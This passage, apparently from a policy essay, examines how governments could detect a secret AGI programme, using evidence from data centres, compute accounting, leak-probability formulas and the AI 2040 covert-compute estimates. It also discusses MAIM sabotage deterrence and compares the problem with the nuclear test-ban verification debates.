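A secret state programme would probably leave fewer of these traces. It could test its models on a network with no connection to the internet, and it would not need to publish proofs to impress customers. Even a company that advertises some results can hide others, as the withheld cryptography findings show. But a government gains little from a model it never uses, and using it could make rivals suspicious if they noticed unusually skilful cyberattacks or a run of unexplained military inventions. Those signs would appear only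 after the model had been trained.

### Telling one use of a site from another

Analysts would prefer to discover a secret project before it produces results. That means finding out what a known data centre is doing, for which they have several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it could distinguish | Could a foreign state get it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Training from everyday use | Only by spying; satellites see heat, not rapid changes in power |
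| Compute accounting | Declared work from undeclared work | No, because it needs the operator's cooperation |
| Staff clearances | Classified work from commercial work | Partly, from job advertisements, spies or stolen records |
| Contracts | Who is paying, and roughly how much | Yes, but late and with parts missing |
| Published results or incidents | Whether someone has an unusual capability | Yes, if the owner publishes them or a victim notices |

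During training, power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm because the chips calculate and exchange results in step. Power use for answering the public's questions follows the users' working day instead. Detecting the training rhythm takes detailed readings from inside the data centre. An infrared satellite might detect a difference between day and night, but cooling equipment smooths out changes in heat that last only seconds.

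Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from everyday use. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones. While generating attempts, it does much the same work as a model that serves customers. Even a perfect power reading would reveal little at an American AI company's site, because training is expected there and the reading can't show whether the new model belongs to the company or the government.

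Compute accounting could get closer to an answer. Baker and colleagues describe a way to check whether an operator's declared jobs explain everything its chips have done:

1. The operator declares its jobs and keeps records that allow inspectors to repeat them.
2. Inspectors rerun selected parts on secure chips that both sides trust. If the results match, the job was real and they know how much compute it took.
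3. They add up the declared jobs and compare the total with an estimate from power meters or other sensors.

If a site with 100,000 H100s can perform 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days but its declared jobs add up to only 4 × 10²⁶, the missing third would be enough to train a model with more than nine times the compute of GPT-4. But if inspectors can estimate the total only to within 10%, an operator could hide 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times GPT-4's training compute, without any obvious discrepancy.

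Nobody can yet do this reliably for a whole site. Baker and colleagues say engineers still need to develop suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and better estimates of how efficiently a given job should run. They also expect operators to be able to cheat such systems until researchers make substantial progress. Confidential jobs add to the difficulty, because the operators of a site used for classified work would have things to hide from foreign inspectors even if they had no AGI project.

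Staff clearances are easier to observe, because job advertisements often state when a post requires one. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, argues that a shortage of clearances, rather than chips, is holding back such a cloud. But Leidos alone has more than 50,000 employees and does a great deal of secret government work, so a few more advertisements for cleared AI engineers would mean little.

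A sudden change inside a leading AI company would be stronger evidence. The America First Policy Institute estimates that over half of the researchers at top American AI companies are foreign nationals, and the government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. If a company moved its best team to classified work, many members would have to stay behind. They would notice that half their colleagues had stopped discussing their work, and they wouldn't be bound by any secrecy agreement with the government. The government could try to avoid this by recruiting only citizens, but it would lose talent. It could also make exceptions for key people, but that would increase the risk of spies.

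A foreign state might also steal the government's personnel records. In 2015 American officials disclosed that hackers, whom they linked to China, had taken files on about 21.5 million people from the government's background-check system. An intelligence service could compare a list of clearance holders with a list of AI researchers to find researchers with clearances, though the match would not show what they work on.

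Contracts can reveal more about purpose than clearances do, but they can become public too late. The Intercept published the Pentagon documents 14 months after the companies signed the original deals, and it was still waiting for records of three companies' work on classified networks. A 100-day training run could have finished long before then. Anyone in Beijing could read the same redacted documents.

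Baker and colleagues examine six main methods for checking compliance with an agreement, and describe only national intelligence as possibly feasible for one state acting alone. A foreign government that wants to know how American companies use their data centres therefore depends mainly on spies, hackers and people who reveal what they know.

### How this might look from Beijing

A Chinese analyst could build a worrying case from public American documents. An official commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Scientific American reports that the order creating the Genesis Mission describes the AI race as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". AI companies withhold their best models, contractors plan to train AI in classified data centres, and the NSA has reportedly asked two companies to pause their cryptography research.

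The official vocabulary could also easily make a foreign reader suspect a secret project to build AI far beyond human ability, which is what "super intelligence" originally meant. In September 2026 President Trump began to use the phrase for AI in general (Croxton, 2026). On 4 October he put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

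It is a task force that coordinates policy. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, and its other members include the heads of the consumer-protection and federal personnel agencies. Searching American documents for "super intelligence" could therefore mislead a Chinese analyst as easily as searching Chinese documents for *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mislead an American one.

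Adding up the clues would also exaggerate the danger. Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% belief in a secret American programme and finds five clues, each twice as likely if the programme exists as if it doesn't. If the clues were independent, they would raise that belief to 63%. But most of them could follow from a single fact, that the United States openly wants to lead in AI and use it for defence. If the five clues together are only as strong as one, the belief should rise to about 10%.

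American analysts read China in much the same way. *America's Superintelligence Project* suggests that about $250 billion in announced Chinese infrastructure spending, adjusted for local prices, could be seen as "a first decisive move" towards a national superintelligence strategy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission refers to "ostensibly private" Chinese efforts to build advanced models. By that standard, Beijing could say the same of OpenAI and Anthropic, since both have had Pentagon contracts. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. They could do so by encouraging each side to see ordinary ambition as a secret weapons programme.

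The Harrises believe China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that it may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. Their report draws on interviews with insiders, but outsiders can't check such a sweeping claim. If it is true, Chinese spies might be able to give their government better evidence than official slogans that no secret programme is under way, at least in those companies.

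Removing the spies would make American models harder to steal, but it would also deprive Beijing of some of its best evidence against a false alarm. Chinese leaders might notice only that their sources had stopped reporting just as the companies began more classified work.

Chinese precautions could create the same doubts in Washington. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes hypothetical Chinese responses to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. In one, a senior official suggests that developers should share breakthrough models with ministries and large companies before releasing them. If developers did this, American analysts would see fewer new Chinese models and more official involvement in the unreleased ones. They would have to decide whether China was guarding against misuse or had begun a secret programme.

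## How likely is detection? The AI 2040 estimate and the dispute over deterrence

Analysts in Washington or Beijing have to decide how worried to be about a secret AGI programme, whether they have found some worrying clues or none. Part of that decision is a simple calculation, but finding well-founded numbers to use in it is much harder.

### What an alarm is worth, and what silence is worth

Bayes' rule, which earlier showed how weak Iraq's aluminium tubes were as evidence, also works for a whole search. Take a government that sees a 5% chance that a rival has a secret AGI programme. It runs a search that catches 80% of real programmes and raises a false alarm 2% of the time when there is nothing to find. The sum is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary rivals:

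- 50 of them have a programme. The search catches 40 and misses 10.
- 950 of them have none. The search raises a false alarm about 19 and is rightly silent about 931.

Of the 59 alarms, 40 are real, so an alarm raises the government's belief from 5% to 68%. Of the 941 silences, 10 hide a programme, so silence lowers it to about 1%. The same rule in general form is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a programme ÷ chance of it if there is none).

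Before any alarm, the odds that a programme exists are 1 to 19. An alarm is 40 times as likely with a programme as without one (80% ÷ 2%), so an alarm raises the odds to 40 to 19.

All the inputs are open to dispute, and the answer is sensitive to them. Each row of the table after the first changes one input.

| | Belief after an alarm | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 68% | 1% |
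| Starting belief of 0.5% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Starting belief of 20% | 91% | 5% |
| Search catches only 30% of programmes | 44% | 4% |
| False alarms 6% of the time | 41% | 1% |

Two analysts who agree about what a satellite picture shows can therefore still disagree about what it means, because one started with a prior probability of 0.5% and the other with 20%. The catch rate is the least certain input because analysts can measure it only on sites that nobody was hiding, which makes the measured rate too high. The false-alarm rate may also rise if AI spreads as much disinformation as *Espionage in Our AI Future* expects, because agencies would receive more false reports.

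Repeating the search also makes a false alarm more likely. If an innocent country has an independent 2% risk of setting off a false alarm each year, it has an 18% chance of setting off at least one within ten years.

### When two sources are really one

A second alarm from an independent source with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 40 again and raise the belief from 68% to 99%. If the second source only repeated the first one's report, the belief should stay at 68%.

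Most real cases fall in between. For example, two agencies might study the same guarded construction site. If the site is harmless and the first agency has wrongly flagged it, the second has a 50% chance of making the same mistake. If the site does house a programme, the second agency confirms it 90% of the time. The second alarm is then only 1.8 times as likely with a programme as without one, and it raises the estimated probability of a programme from 68% to 79%. An analyst who treated the agencies as independent would report near-certainty despite a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The Iraq assessments of 2002 had this weakness because several claims depended on the same few informants.

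Finding nothing is likewise weaker evidence when searches share blind spots. Two independent searches that both found nothing would lower the estimated probability of a secret programme to 0.2%. But satellite surveys and records of new power lines both miss a programme that runs inside an established cloud company. If a programme would most probably be hidden there, the second search adds almost nothing to the first, and the probability stays near 1%.

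Combining detection methods that fail for different reasons therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. For example, a disguise that defeats a camera doesn't stop an engineer from defecting.

### How long a secret survives its staff

The chance that an insider talks is harder to estimate than the chance that a satellite sees a cooling tower. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate it in order to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings were faked. Suppose each of N people has a small chance p of exposing the secret in any one year. The chance that at least one of them does so within t years is

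1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

The term 1 − p is the chance that one person stays silent for one year, and the secret survives only if all N people stay silent for all t years.

This is a simplified form. The version Grimes restates in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) uses the chance of a leak in one year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, as a constant failure rate. The two versions agree closely for small groups, but the simplified one gives higher probabilities of a leak for very large groups.

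Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had come out, including PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme. His value most favourable to secrecy was about 4 in a million per year. The table applies this and two higher values to a small AGI team that works for two years and a large programme that lasts five.

| | 4 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 people, 2 years | 0.4% | 9.5% | 63% |
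| 20,000 people, 5 years | 33% | Over 99.9% | Practically certain |

For the small team, a leak could be anything from extremely unlikely to probable, depending on p, which nobody knows to within a factor of 100. The formula is still useful for comparing programmes. If p is the same for both, the large programme accumulates 100 times as many person-years of risk as the small one.

Grimes's estimate of p could be too high or too low. He used only secrets that had been exposed, which makes people look more likely to leak than they are. But he also counted about 30,000 NSA employees as sharing the PRISM secret. Far fewer probably knew of it, and a smaller number of insiders would imply a higher p for each.

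Deciding whom to count in N is just as hard. If all 65,000 people in the Soviet biological weapons programme could have exposed it, even the lowest p implies a 98% chance of a leak within 15 years. If only 5,000 knew enough to expose it, the chance falls to 26%. Pasechnik defected after about 15 years, which is consistent with either estimate.

Grimes also assumes that people act independently and that their chance of talking is constant. Colleagues in a closed town share loyalties and fears, so they may all stay silent. They can also react to the same event, such as an arrest that frightens the others or a scandal that prompts several to speak. People who have retired or lost faith in the project are more likely to talk than new recruits.

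Most importantly, a leak leads to detection only if someone hears it, believes it and passes it to a person who can act on it. The Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leaks, yet Germany learned almost nothing. The formula covers none of these steps, so its result is closer to an upper limit on a foreign government's chance of detecting the programme.

### Plan A and the missing one per cent

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives a numerical estimate of how much a state could hide, while most writers on hidden AI projects say only that detection is uncertain. The AI Futures Project is an American non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario about a race to superintelligence. Plan A, the main storyline of *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's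 data centres, which delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a first year of inspections spent mostly on accounting. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them. Within a year, every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, about 2,800 H100e, has accounted for its holdings. About 1% of chip sales remain unaccounted for, mainly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners had retired the chips. Analysts use satellite images to find half of those chips in data centres, and the two governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

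A supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the team sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, which makes the range roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e.

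Discussions of the scenario mention two other figures, 1.5 million and 500,000 H100e. The 1.5 million was the team's median estimate of a secret project's compute, before accounting for the chance that the other side detects it. The 500,000 is the amount the team gave the secret project in one branch of the story. These are about 0.75% and 0.25% of the world total, so both are inside the range.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the scenario, gives another figure in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), saying that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% looks like the top of the team's range, rounded up. Hamamoto points out that in the main text, each side becomes confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.

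The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently, which no government has had to do yet, and that inspectors have access to Chinese sites. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard, since Washington could strongly suspect a secret programme long before it had proof.

Without a deal, far more chips could go missing. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the top of the AI 2040 range. Ordinary companies probably own most of the smuggled chips and would have little reason to refuse an amnesty, but the comparison still shows how much tighter the scenario's controls are than today's.

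Even 500,000 H100e would be hard to hide physically. With H100s, the project would need about 700 MW, five times as much as the 100,000-chip cluster discussed earlier, although 2029 chips should need less. The team's worst case is a Chinese project built under a hydroelectric dam. The dam would help hide the project by supplying electricity and a large flow of cold water, so it wouldn't need a new power line or cooling towers.

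### Why the hidden project should fall behind

Alexander reports that the team calculated a state with 1.5% of its compute hidden would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach a decisive advantage. The main reason is that it would have too few chips. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e are used for AI research and development, so a secret project with 500,000 would have a two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else uses for that work.

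How much that slows it down depends on how research speed responds to compute. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 100 million H100e could get from automated AI research to superintelligence in one year, and that speed rises with the square root of compute. A project with 1/200 of that compute would then take about 14 years, and one with 1.5 million H100e about eight. The 14 years become eight if compute matters somewhat less than the square root implies, and 24 if it matters somewhat more. "North of a decade" is a reasonable estimate from such numbers, but it could easily be off by a factor of two.

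The secret project also fails to grow, because inspectors in the chip factories prevent it from getting more chips and its existing ones wear out. Hamamoto gives the scenario's world total for 2034 as 60 billion H100e, 120,000 times what the hidden project started with. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that most such chips fail after about five years of use, and did not recall the supplement addressing this. If chips do fail that soon, a project that needs a decade would also have to hide replacements in advance.

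Algorithms are the weak point, because under Plan A nearly all AI research is public and a secret project can read it. If algorithms kept improving about threefold a year, hidden chips with 200 times less computing power than the world's research chips could, in less than five years, do what all those research chips could do at the start. The rest of the world would also have advanced, but a model that was dangerous in 2029 would still be dangerous in 2034.

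The plan is designed around this problem. Because a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips, the two governments hold back algorithmic progress and let AI improve mainly through more chips. The estimate of a decade therefore assumes that regulators have slowed algorithmic research a great deal, and it is little guide to how long a secret project would need today.

### Doubts inside the team and outside it

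The AI Futures Project calls its modelling of covert projects a best guess. Its members had different intuitions while writing and remain substantially uncertain. They expect secret projects to be much more worrying if the deal comes after AI systems have begun to automate AI research, which may be the more likely case. Hamamoto reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal begins.

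By 2040, the governments in the story are very confident that no secret project exists. This is partly because they have reliable lie detectors and can check what a data centre is doing without learning its secrets. A member of the team thought inspectors would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e even without these inventions, but was less sure. Today's polygraphs are unreliable, so the less certain judgement is more relevant for now.

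One critic compared the hidden chips with brains. By a common estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 can do at least that many, so 1.5 million H100e might in principle run more than a million minds. Nobody knows how to write such efficient software, but the estimate of a decade holds only if no one discovers a far better algorithm. The team replied that this is why Plan A restrains algorithms and not chips. That is a good reason for the policy, but it doesn't make such a discovery impossible.

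Another commenter thought the team was too afraid of secret projects. He preferred destroying the factories that make advanced chips, and estimated that once they were gone, spies would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a secret project. He thought the other side would then very likely bomb it, and that neither government would try because both knew this. A second reader replied that each country would still be tempted to cheat, because it could gain from having a stronger AI than its rival no matter how dangerous both thought it was.

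The team made a different objection. Under Plan A, a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would hardly matter because the open projects would be so far ahead. If the world had stopped AI development altogether, the same cluster might host the most advanced project anywhere, which could slowly improve its algorithms for ten years. A stricter treaty could therefore make the same amount of cheating more dangerous as well as easier to notice.

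Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, considers the chip accounting beside the point. He notes that individual members of the AI 2040 team give Plan A only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. In his view, a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a whole. It does not refute the estimate of hidden compute, but that estimate describes a world that even the team thinks is unlikely.

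### Sabotage as a deterrent

Without a deal, governments might try to stop each other by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI.

The argument for deterrence starts with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and may then be able to dominate everyone else. The state can tolerate neither outcome, so it will disable the rival's project before it succeeds. Each side knows the other would do the same, so neither makes a bid for dominance.

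The state can escalate in steps. It can begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers covertly sabotage a training run. The next step is open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and the last is bombs or missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think a public American crash programme would start this process, and give "extreme escalation" as the typical outcome of such a programme.

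The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the victim of a nuclear attack would know about it and need only retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to find a rival's project, judge how far it has got, and act before it succeeds.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, made this objection in a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers. He argued that states cannot observe each other's progress reliably enough for the threat to work:

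- Chips, electricity and data centres are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many observers in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed relatively little compute.
- A breakthrough could come so quickly that a rival would learn of it too late to interfere.
- Research is spread over many companies and thousands of people, all of whom a rival would have to watch.
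- The spying itself could look like preparation for an attack and set off the conflict that it was meant to prevent.

Missed projects and false alarms are both dangerous, because a state is not deterring a project it has failed to detect and may attack a harmless data centre it mistakes for one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors rely mainly on espionage to fill the gap. AI companies have weak security and large staffs, so a capable intelligence service can read their messages and recruit their employees. A rival doesn't need to understand every new algorithm if it can learn that a company is about to hand its research over to AI systems at scale, which would also require a large number of chips. They also suggest that governments could agree to inspections, with AI systems doing some of the checking so that inspectors learn fewer secrets.

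This is a reasonable answer for the leading American companies, which Chinese spies may well have penetrated already. It is much weaker for a secret state project. Hackers who can sabotage a training run can also see what is being trained, because they are inside the network, but a state must find the project before it can do either. MAIM would therefore deter open projects best, and would give a government that wanted to continue anyway a strong reason to hide its work.

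### How sure a government would have to be

The ladder of options offers a partial reply to Arnold, because a state can match its response to its confidence. Let B be the harm of leaving a real programme alone and C the harm of attacking a harmless one. An attack makes sense, on these terms, only if

chance that the programme is real > C ÷ (B + C).

If a quiet cyberattack on the wrong data centre would do a tenth as much harm as an unchecked programme, the threshold is 9%. The 68% probability that follows an alarm in the first example is far above it. If bombing the wrong site could start a war four times as bad as the programme, the threshold is 80%, and the same alarm is not enough to justify bombing. A government that struck after every such alarm would hit a harmless target about one time in three.

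Leaders will not agree on B and C. A government that believes its survival is at stake will assign B an enormous value, and by that calculation almost any suspicion justifies an attack. General Groves reasoned similarly about a German bomb.

The milder options may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is sympathetic to slowing down but sceptical of deterrence, warns that AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Every security improvement that protects a model from theft makes this outcome more likely, as does moving a project underground, where only very heavy bombs could reach it.

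In September 2026 CNAS, the American think tank that had estimated chip smuggling, published a report that raised the possibility of attacking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the idea as a recommendation and says it was widely criticised as reckless, but such a summary is not reliable evidence of how firmly CNAS supported strikes. Chinese planners are unlikely to be reassured even if CNAS only raised the possibility, and the discussion gives them another reason to build where satellites cannot see.

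*AI 2040* describes a more orderly version of the same threat, called mutually assured compute destruction. Under Plan A, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other's forces. Each side would expect to lose its newest chips if the deal collapsed, so neither would gain much by breaking it. This solves the observation problem for declared chips, because both governments know exactly where they are, but not for the 1% of chips that might be somewhere else.

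### How many inspections are enough?

American, British and Soviet negotiators spent five years on a similar problem when they tried to ban nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground much like a small earthquake. In 1958 scientists from both sides met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 to 180 monitoring stations, which they expected to identify most explosions of five kilotons or more, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The network would still leave perhaps 20 to 100 tremors a year unexplained. New American test data soon suggested there would be many more.

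Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by drilling for radioactive debris at the site, but the two governments disagreed about how many inspections to allow. The United States at first wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory and had come down to seven by early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

Scientists could calculate the chance that each number of inspections would find a secret test. If one of 75 unexplained tremors in a year were a secret test, three random inspections would have a 4% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 9% chance. If ten of the tremors were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 35% and 65%. Real inspectors would do better, because they would start with the most suspicious tremors.

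But seismologists could not say whether 65% was enough, because that depended on how much a series of small secret tests would help the Soviet Union, how much a cheat would fear exposure, and what two-thirds of the US Senate would vote for. The dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven was about how much doubt the United States could tolerate and how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union would accept. The negotiators never agreed on a number. In August 1963 the three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without inspections on the others' territory, and went on testing underground.

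American officials later adopted a more practical standard. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for President Reagan, argued that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Some cheating can go unnoticed if it is too small or too slow to matter. Plan A relies on the same idea. Its inspectors may miss 1% of the world's chips, but the AI Futures Project expects about ten years to pass before those chips could be decisive.

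Nuclear negotiators applying this standard could debate the same threshold for five years, because a five-kiloton explosion was as significant in 1963 as it had been in 1958. But the number of hidden chips that would count as significant falls whenever someone finds a better algorithm, so a limit on unregistered compute that was safe when governments agreed to it could be too high a few years later.
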